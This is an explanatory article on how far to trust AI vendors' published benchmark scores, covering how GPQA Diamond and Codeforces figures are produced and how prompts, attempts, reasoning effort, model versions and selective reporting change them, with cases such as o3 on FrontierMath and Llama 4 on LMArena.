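# How far to trust the benchmark scores AI companies publish: GPQA, Codeforces percentiles and the checks on them

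## What a published benchmark score is

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies that build AI models publish benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and they usually run the tests themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did so when it announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) placed o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and above "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a collection of hard science questions. OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the same GPQA questions. It cautioned that beating them did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, only more proficient at some of the problems.

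These claims were based on a contest rating of 1,673 and an accuracy of 77.3%. The accuracy figure is old now, since the leading models of 2026 get about 95% on the same science questions. But companies still announce models this way, and the company that sells the model still supplies both the figure and the comparison with people. The following sections show how a reader can check much of such a claim.

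The vendor is the company that built the model and publishes the score, as OpenAI did for o1. An independent evaluator is an organisation that runs the test itself and did not build the model. Epoch AI, for example, tests models from many vendors and publishes the results.

### From a question to a score

OpenAI's 77.3% came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists wrote and checked. Epoch AI uses this test to explain how benchmarking works because it is fairly simple to run.

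One of its questions appears in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public collection of test programs. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would make it possible to tell them apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts? A state's energy is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough.

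The evaluator's program first puts the question and its four options into a template, a fixed text with instructions for the model. Under the Inspect Evals template, the reply must consist of the word "ANSWER" and a letter from A to D. Other programs use different wording, and one that OpenAI published includes instructions to think step by step and put the letter on the last line.

The model then writes a reply piece by piece, and at most settings it picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get answer A on one run and C on the next. Evaluators call each reply a sample.

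Next, the program extracts the answer letter from the model's text, normally by searching for a set pattern such as "Answer:" followed by A, B, C or D. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the documentation for another company's leaderboard, describes an extra step in which the program deletes the model's thinking before searching, so that an option the model considered and rejected isn't counted as its answer. A badly written pattern can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, which would lower the model's score for a reason unrelated to its knowledge of science.

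The evaluator compares each answer with the answer key and gives it one point or none. Some models refuse some questions, so the evaluator must also decide how to score refusals. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with an option that passes refused questions to an older Claude model. Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond that way. When refusals counted as wrong answers, the score fell to about 56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

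The published score is the percentage of right answers on the 198 questions. In a run that Inspect Evals published in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, or 142 right answers. One question is worth about half a percentage point. Picking letters at random would score about 25%. Many evaluators ask every question several times to reduce the effect of luck in any single reply. Liquid AI asks each one five times and divides the number of right answers by 990.

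The measured score still varies somewhat by chance. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, was 3.2 percentage points for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 run.

### How specialists built GPQA

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". The full set has 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. A second expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another expert tried the new version. Skilled people from other fields then tried the questions with unrestricted web access.

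The test is called "Google-proof" because those outsiders got only 34% of the questions right, despite spending over 30 minutes on each on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Diamond, the hardest part of the set, keeps questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, though a question could also qualify if one specialist was right and the other had made a clear mistake.

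The label is about people using a search engine. It gives no assurance about a model that may have been trained on the questions, which have been on the internet since their release. Contamination is a model's exposure to the test questions or their answers before or during the test. For instance, a model trained on text that included the quantum question and its answer could give the right letter without working anything out.

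The average score depends on the mix of subjects. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that 47% of the questions are chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, which leaves only about 20 biology questions. In OpenAI's appendix, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so its headline score of 77.3% is at least 8 points away from its score in any one subject.

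GPQA was designed for research on what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight: how people can supervise an AI system on questions whose answers they cannot easily verify themselves. Questions that a clever outsider cannot answer even with a search engine suit that purpose. For some years, models' scores on these questions also differed enough to tell the models apart, and vendors adopted the benchmark for their announcements.

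### What a Codeforces rating expresses

A Codeforces contest, or round, typically lasts about two hours. Contestants all get the same problems, and for each one they write a short program that must turn any valid input into the right output within time and memory limits. The site runs the programs on test cases and ranks the contestants by their points.

A Codeforces rating measures how well a contestant ranks against others in these contests. The site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, explained when he introduced ratings that the site uses everyone's current ratings to calculate each contestant's expected place in a round. Contestants who finish higher than expected gain rating points, and those who finish lower lose them. The formula is close to the Elo system in chess. A rating therefore depends on who else took part, unlike a GPQA Diamond score, which is the share of questions answered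 correctly. OpenAI estimated o1's rating at 1,673 and that of its earlier model GPT-4o at 808, a gap at which the higher-rated contestant should finish ahead nearly every time.

OpenAI got these numbers from simulated contests, not live rounds. It described the conditions as close to the competition rules, and allowed up to 10 submissions. It then turned the rating into a percentile, the share of a stated group of people who score lower. For o1, 89% of Codeforces' human competitors had a lower rating.

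### Attempts, effort and software

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and o1's 77.3% on GPQA Diamond is a pass@1 figure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a problem, the chance that ten attempts in a row fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The same model therefore has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@10 of about 65%.

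The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its pass@k usually rises more slowly than the calculation implies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model that The Next Web (2026) covered on 4 September, includes results from SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had had the same 55.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would have solved about 96% within four. The model could evidently solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra attempts help little with either.

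On a four-option test, pass@k means very little, since a random guesser with ten tries has a 94% chance of picking the right answer at least once. Vendors who sample many answers to each GPQA Diamond question report a majority vote instead, which scores only the most common answer. OpenAI calls this cons@64, for consensus among 64 samples. It raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, but GPT-4o's from 50.6% to 56.1%.

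Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model may think before it answers. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra twice, with 96.3% at the "Xhigh" setting and 96.1% at "Max".

Other benchmarks consist of tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. These tasks require a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and repeated turns. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets a model open files, edit them and run the result.

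Elicitation is the wider term for the choice of settings, tools and attempts used to draw out a model's performance. Poor elicitation can make a good model look weak. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to answer GPQA Diamond properly, and that some companies hosting the model set a lower limit.

### Who ran the test

Launch announcements usually include a table comparing the new model with its rivals. The scores look alike but can have three origins: the vendor ran the test, the vendor copied the score from a rival's own report, or an outsider ran or verified the result. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes all three kinds.

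OpenAI measured most of the scores for its own models itself, in its research environment or through the interface it sells to programmers. It also ran some competitors' models, including the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a test made from clinicians' conversations. A vendor has more reason to learn how to get the best results from its own model than from a competitor's, so it helps to know which models' scores it measured itself.

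For BenchCAD, another test in the table, a footnote cites Anthropic's system card, the technical document issued with a model, for three changes to the test used for Claude's scores. Scores taken from a rival's report were produced with the rival's settings, so two neighbouring columns may show results from slightly different tests.

Outside results appear too. One row gives the Intelligence Index, a combined score that Artificial Analysis computes from its own runs. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis commits to testing all models under identical conditions. OpenAI also notes that the team behind OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, reproduced Claude's results for its official leaderboard.

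The GPQA Diamond row has no footnote about who tested Claude or Google's Gemini. Its 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash matches the figure Artificial Analysis publishes, so OpenAI may have taken it from there.

The vendor decides which test results go into a model's announcement, even when someone else runs the tests. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks that 11 vendors highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and found that 63.2% of the benchmarks were highlighted by only one vendor. They regard the published benchmarks as a selection from what companies test internally, chosen to show a model's particular strengths and how it compares with competitors. GPQA Diamond was used more widely and was the most popular benchmark among Western vendors.

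Companies also change tests for less self-interested reasons. One is saturation, when leading models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. This has happened to GPQA Diamond. On 1 September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking were within 0.75 percentage points of one another, less than the value of two questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Anthropic has also called the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it, according to R&D World.

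Choosing which benchmarks to publish can make a model look better than it is, even when every figure in the table is correct. Vendors do publish some comparisons that they lose. For example, OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on the Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight models, released between 2023 and 2025, with results from its own runs, on GPQA Diamond only. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. One of the eight published scores came from a third party, with the vendor's endorsement. None of the eight pairs differed by more than chance could explain. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison would have revealed large inflation, but not an extra point or so.

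## Reading the announcement: which tests, which model and which rivals

A reader can start checking a benchmark score with only the vendor's announcement, its footnotes, and the accompanying system card or methodology sheet. The reader can use these to identify which tests the vendor reports, which it has dropped since earlier releases, which exact version of the model it tested, which tasks it left out, and where it got each rival's score.

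### A methodology sheet line by line

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (February 2026) reports the scores of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. It is a good document to practise on because it is short and fairly open about rivals.

All Gemini scores are pass@1 unless otherwise specified, and Google averaged several trials on the smaller tests. One exception is CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter physics, where every model's score is pass@8.

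According to the next line of the sheet, the rivals' scores come from their own reports unless an exception is listed. This rule applies to only two of the eight tests, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images. On these two, the table compares Google's measurement of Deep Think with Anthropic's measurement of Claude and OpenAI's measurement of GPT. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, Google used the score at the highest reasoning setting if the vendor had published one, and otherwise the best score it could find. The table may therefore understate what a rival can do.

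Google ran the rivals' models itself on the tests for which it found no published score: Codeforces, the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the theory papers of the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. It also ran all the models on CMT-Benchmark.

Two rivals are missing from parts of these comparisons. Google excluded Claude Opus 4.6 from the mathematics and chemistry olympiads because the model returned empty responses. It omitted GPT-5.2, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, from Codeforces because requests to OpenAI's service kept timing out. Leaving these results out was fairer than counting them as zeros, since a failed connection doesn't show how well a model programs. Empty responses can also come from the service that delivers a model, as Epoch AI found when it tested openly available models through different hosting companies. But Google doesn't report how many responses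 were empty or how often it retried. The sheet also gives no evidence that Deep Think beat GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" setting on Codeforces.

The rest of the sheet covers each test in turn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the ARC-AGI-2 test of abstract visual puzzles, supplied and verified the scores on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score for the older Gemini 3 Pro comes from the company Scale AI's leaderboard, while Google computed Deep Think's score itself, so part of any improvement between the two models could come from the change of tester.

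Independent experts marked the mathematics olympiad answers. Gemini marked the answers for the physics and chemistry olympiads and CMT-Benchmark, so a Google model graded both Google's model and its competitors. Google says outside experts confirmed that Deep Think reached gold-medal standard in physics and chemistry, but it mentions no such check of the rivals' marks. The olympiad tests are also very small, with three problems in physics, six in mathematics and nine in chemistry.

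### Tests that appear and tests that disappear

Baack and colleagues found that vendors mostly highlight different benchmarks, so a missing test is normal and proves little by itself, though it can still be informative. In the July 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 Opus. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four, but had no results to show it.

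A vendor's older announcements make a better comparison, because the vendor has already shown that it can run those tests. When OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported results on tests including Codeforces, GPQA, the AIME mathematics competition, SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing bugs in real software) and MMMU (questions about images). Its table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 still includes GPQA Diamond, but not the other four. OpenAI had an obvious reason to drop AIME, since o4-mini had already scored 99.5% on the 2025 competition with the help of a programming tool. OpenAI doesn't explain on its launch page why it left out Codeforces, though it includes several newer programming tests.

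A test's disappearance is more telling when models still have room to improve on it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 focused on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*. Astra's table omits GDPval but includes other tests of professional work, and Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of them. Artificial Analysis found that Astra improved on long office-type projects but got worse on long-context reasoning and on a benchmark weighted towards economically valuable tasks, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's own long-context test showed a gain. Both long-context results may be correct, but OpenAI's table includes only the favourable one.

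A new version of a test can also change a model's rank. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi lost that position the following week, when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index.

### Tasks left out of a test

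A vendor can also report a score on a familiar test after running only part of it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 of them for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI said in a footnote that it couldn't run the other 23 on its internal systems.

If a model solves 334 of the 477 tasks (70%), its score on the full test could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it would have solved them all. The omission leaves about 4.6 percentage points of uncertainty, enough to reverse a close ranking against a rival that ran all 500. Comparisons among OpenAI's own models in that announcement are safer, because OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for each.

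Refusals create a similar problem, and vendors handle them differently. In the Astra table, OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. Anthropic was stricter with its own model on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Fable 5 got zero wherever its safeguards intervened, according to Vellum, a software company that reprinted Anthropic's results. Anyone comparing Fable's scores across tests needs to know which rule applied.

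Some faults don't show up in the documents because the vendor may not know about them. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models on SWE-bench when it launched. Then an outside developer noticed that the test environment contained the complete history of each software project, including later changes. The model had read the existing fixes, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

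### The version of the model

A model's name may cover several versions, and the highest score may belong to one that most customers can't use. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security organisations. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% using OpenAI's own coding software. Anthropic therefore led by 4.6 points with the restricted model and by 0.9 points with the one on general sale.

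The best-known dispute over versions is about o3 and FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built. In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that o3 could get "over 25%", while every other available model scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* (BusinessGhana) and *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) describe several possible reasons for the gap.

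One possible reason the scores differ is test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Chen had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" in the announcement. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later measured. Epoch AI's result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but most people remembered only the higher score. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold.

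Another reason is that OpenAI had changed the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December preview, described the released o3 as "a different model", tuned for chat and use in products, and said that all the released versions used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so benchmark results might differ. The foundation also found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

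The problem set had changed too. Epoch AI used 290 problems in April, and OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. The change can't easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 right answers. If the larger set contained all the earlier problems and o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would still have scored about 16%.

The change of model has the best support, since OpenAI and an outside tester both confirmed it. But no outsider, including Epoch AI, has published a run of the December version under the April conditions, so we can't tell how many points each cause accounts for. The scores are old now, and GPT-6 Astra gets 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

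### Who paid for FrontierMath

The o3 announcement also raised a question about FrontierMath's independence. OpenAI had paid for the test, and this became public only when the company announced its record score. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems for which it was to receive only the questions. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

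Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked for permission before it introduced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI explained OpenAI's ownership and access to the solutions only later. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it should have been more open.

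None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the two organisations had a verbal agreement that it would not. But holding the solutions gives a company an advantage over its rivals, even if it only uses them to check how well a new model is doing. A reader who saw the 25% in December 2024 could not have known this. It is worth checking who paid for a benchmark and who holds the answers, particularly when the sponsor's model comes first.

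### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is a clearer case of a score that belonged to a different model. The score came from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating, similar to a chess rating.

In a launch message reprinted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference", and changed its rules (Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons,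 according to The Decoder (2025). When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was a senior insider, but according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark supports the evidence from LMArena but adds little detail. The launch message included the words "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have seen that the rating might not apply to the released model.

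### Versions tested in private

Shortly after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried many other versions on Chatbot Arena. They collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4, or 43 including those on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. Vendors did not have to publish the scores of the versions they abandoned.

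This matters because every rating includes some luck, so the best of many ratings tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

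LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena correctly pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies were within the normal margin of error, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a vendor who can choose between two equally good copies will choose the one that scored higher by chance. LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain shrinks as new votes come in.

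The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as LMArena had room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation.

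LMArena and its critics agree that vendors could test several versions in private and that the public saw a score only for the one released. LMArena considers this useful because it helps companies find the version people like best. Willison objected that it encourages companies to game the system and hides how the other versions did. LMArena promised that if a vendor had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. An Arena rating is therefore more reliable some weeks after launch than on launch day.

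### The source of a rival's score

Even an accurate score for a rival may be out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 and reported a lead of 50.4% to 35.7% on GPQA. Chan found that the GPT-4 scores in the announcement mostly came from OpenAI's launch of the original model a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the tests for which both had scores. Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in use. Chan also considered outright fraud in such announcements rare, and thought their specific claims were almost always correct but their headlines were often misleading.

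A vendor may also test its own model under better conditions than its rivals. OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after telling it to reason step by step. The other models in the chart were given no such instruction. Tested the same way as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned the instruction in the caption, but not that the other models hadn't received it.

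The largest difference of this kind in 2026 was between two OpenAI models. The Astra table gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software, without those changes. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the like-for-like improvement is still very large. OpenAI knew that the settings also helped Sol, because it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) five weeks earlier.

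Companies sometimes publish scores that favor a rival. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%, according to Vellum, while OpenAI's own later table gave it 18.1%. In two other rows of its table, OpenAI credited Anthropic's Fable with the scores of Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, a substitution more likely to help Anthropic than to hurt it.

### Scores that change after the launch

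Announcements can change after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI altered several scores within about a day. Astra's listed rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and then back. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, according to TNW.

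Some changes, including higher scores for two Claude models on HealthBench Professional, went against OpenAI's interest. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and set-ups. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on training data and evaluation, said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that vendors state what they changed whenever they revise a published figure.

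Dated notes on OpenAI's launch page for o3 record that the company updated two image-test results because of a changed instruction to the model, and later corrected the results of a programming test. If a launch page has no such notes, a reader who wants to quote a score from it should save a dated copy.

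## How prompts, tools, attempts and thinking time change a score

Some parts of a test's set-up change a score by less than the few percentage points OpenAI mentioned after revising the Astra table, and others by far more. On GPQA Diamond, rewording the prompt hardly changes a modern model's score, but turning off the model's thinking can lower it by more than 20 points. On tests with many steps, such as fixing bugs, the scaffold can affect the score as much as the model does.

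Vendors often use footnotes to disclose how they ran a benchmark. The details to look for are the prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, number of attempts, tools and scaffold.

### Prompt and temperature

Temperature is a number that controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. At 0 the model always picks the most likely piece, and at higher settings it picks less likely pieces more often.

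GPQA Diamond has no standard prompt or temperature. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run the test and found that they all differed. The program from EleutherAI, a research group, asks the model to think step by step and defaults to a temperature of 0 for models it reaches over the internet. One of OpenAI's programs uses 0.5. A separate program for OpenAI's gpt-oss models uses 1.0 and doesn't ask for step-by-step thinking.

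Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same program, so the range is no evidence that any of the prompts was better. Older models were more sensitive to wording, probably because they often reasoned only when asked to.

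Prompts still matter on longer tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs in real software, and the evaluator marks each fix by running the project's own tests. A model that renames a function while tidying up the code can fail even if its fix is sound, because those tests still use the old name. In its own runs, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI therefore tells models not to modify the tests.

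When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it disclosed "a minor prompt addition" for SWE-bench Verified, an instruction for the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests first. On τ²-bench, a customer service test in which a second model plays the customer, Anthropic added instructions aimed at Claude's "known failure modes". It also changed the simulated customer's instructions in one part of the test so that the customer wouldn't end the conversation incorrectly.

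OpenAI also added text to the prompt when it tested GPT-5.1 on the same part of τ²-bench. A footnote in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) describes the addition as "a short, generically helpful prompt". GPT-5.1 scored 95.6% with it, slightly below the older GPT-5. Neither company published a score without the extra text, so we can't tell how much it helped. An instruction aimed at a model's known mistakes on one test may do little for a customer who uses the model for different work.

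### Reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, describes how Claude restates the question, tries approaches, abandons those that fail and checks intermediate results. With thinking off, the model has to get everything right in a single pass. Customers pay the same rate for the thinking as for the answer.

In December 2025, for example, the Inspect Evals documentation listed GPQA Diamond scores of 65.2% for GPT-5.1 and 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had reported 88.1% for GPT-5.1, and Anthropic 83.4% for Sonnet 4.5. These gaps of about 23 and 12 points are much too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors of the Inspect Evals scores were just over 3 points. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.1 leading by almost 5 points in the companies' figures but trailing by more than 6 in the Inspect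 Evals run.

The two companies' documentation suggests that the gap between these scores comes from different thinking settings rather than from vendors inflating their results. OpenAI measured its 88.1% at "high" effort, but its reference page for the model, *GPT-5.1*, lists "none" as the default when a program doesn't request an effort level. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't think either unless a program turns thinking on, according to Anthropic's table of defaults. The example commands in the Inspect Evals documentation name a model but include no reasoning setting, so the evaluators very probably tested both models with thinking off.

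This is an inference, because Inspect Evals doesn't state the setting, but other evidence supports it. GPT-5.1 finished the 198 questions in about two minutes and Sonnet 4.5 in about five, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes in the same series of runs and scored 92.9%. The speed of each company's service also affects these times. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning at 72.7%, only two more correct answers than in the Inspect Evals run. The evidence for GPT-5.1 is weaker, since we have only the default setting and the short running time.

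Anthropic doesn't state the thinking setting behind its own GPQA Diamond score, though it mentions extended thinking in its notes on several other tests. A model with thinking off can also reason in its visible reply if the prompt allows it, and it's unclear whether the Inspect Evals prompt does. The sample prompt in the documentation allows only an answer letter, but the program's step-by-step reasoning option is on by default.

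The 65.2% is a fair measurement of how GPT-5.1 performs for customers who keep the default effort setting, but it is far too low as an estimate of the best the model can do on these questions.

Default settings can also distort comparisons between generations of a model. Anthropic left thinking off by default in Sonnet 4.5 but turned it on in Sonnet 5. An evaluator who ran the same command on both would compare one model without thinking to another with it, and might credit the newer model with the whole difference. The error could be large. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then a combination of ten tests, Sonnet 4.5 scored 61 with thinking and 49 without, according to R&D World. The older Sonnet 4 scored 57 with thinking, so turning thinking on in Sonnet 4.5 added 12 points, three times the 4-point gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on in both.

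More thinking eventually stops helping. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did no better on GPQA Diamond at "Max" than at "Xhigh". Models with similar scores can also use very different amounts of thinking. These figures come from the 2026 ranking by Vals AI:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.9% | 3,810 | 37 seconds |
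| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 17,510 | 3 min 23 s |
| DeepSeek V4 | 89.4% | 32,670 | 15 min |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.1% | 20,990 | 9 min 5 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 6,370 | 63 seconds |

The top and bottom scores in this table differ by only about two percentage points, or four questions. If the companies bill nearly all the tokens as output, a question costs about 5 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra and 44 cents with Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 uses the most tokens but costs only about 13 cents a question, because its price per token is much lower.

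Effort levels with the same name aren't comparable across vendors, because each vendor decides how much thinking "high" or "max" allows. Snorkel AI (2026) therefore lists both the effort level and the cost on Senior SWE-Bench, its test of harder programming tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks on a single trial, a 40% improvement over Claude Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at a lower effort level than Opus 4.8, "high" rather than "max", and with an output cost of $1.80, about half the $3.43 for Opus 4.8.

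In a vendor's table, the thinking-time setting may appear as "(high)" after the model's name or in a footnote such as "200K thinking budget", which means up to 200,000 tokens of thinking. If the table omits it, an outsider checking the score has to guess the setting.

### Several attempts and one answer

Anthropic's main SWE-bench Verified score for Sonnet 4.5, 77.2%, was "averaged over 10 trials". Averaging doesn't raise a score, but vendors can raise one by making several attempts at each question and choosing one to submit. The simplest way to choose is by majority vote.

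Suppose a test has ten questions. On eight of them, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. On the other two, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 80%. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2 out of 10, or 52%.

If the model answers each question 64 times and submits its most common answer, it gets each of the eight easier questions right about 95% of the time and the two harder ones almost never. Generating 64 times as many answers raises the expected score to about 76% without any change to the model.

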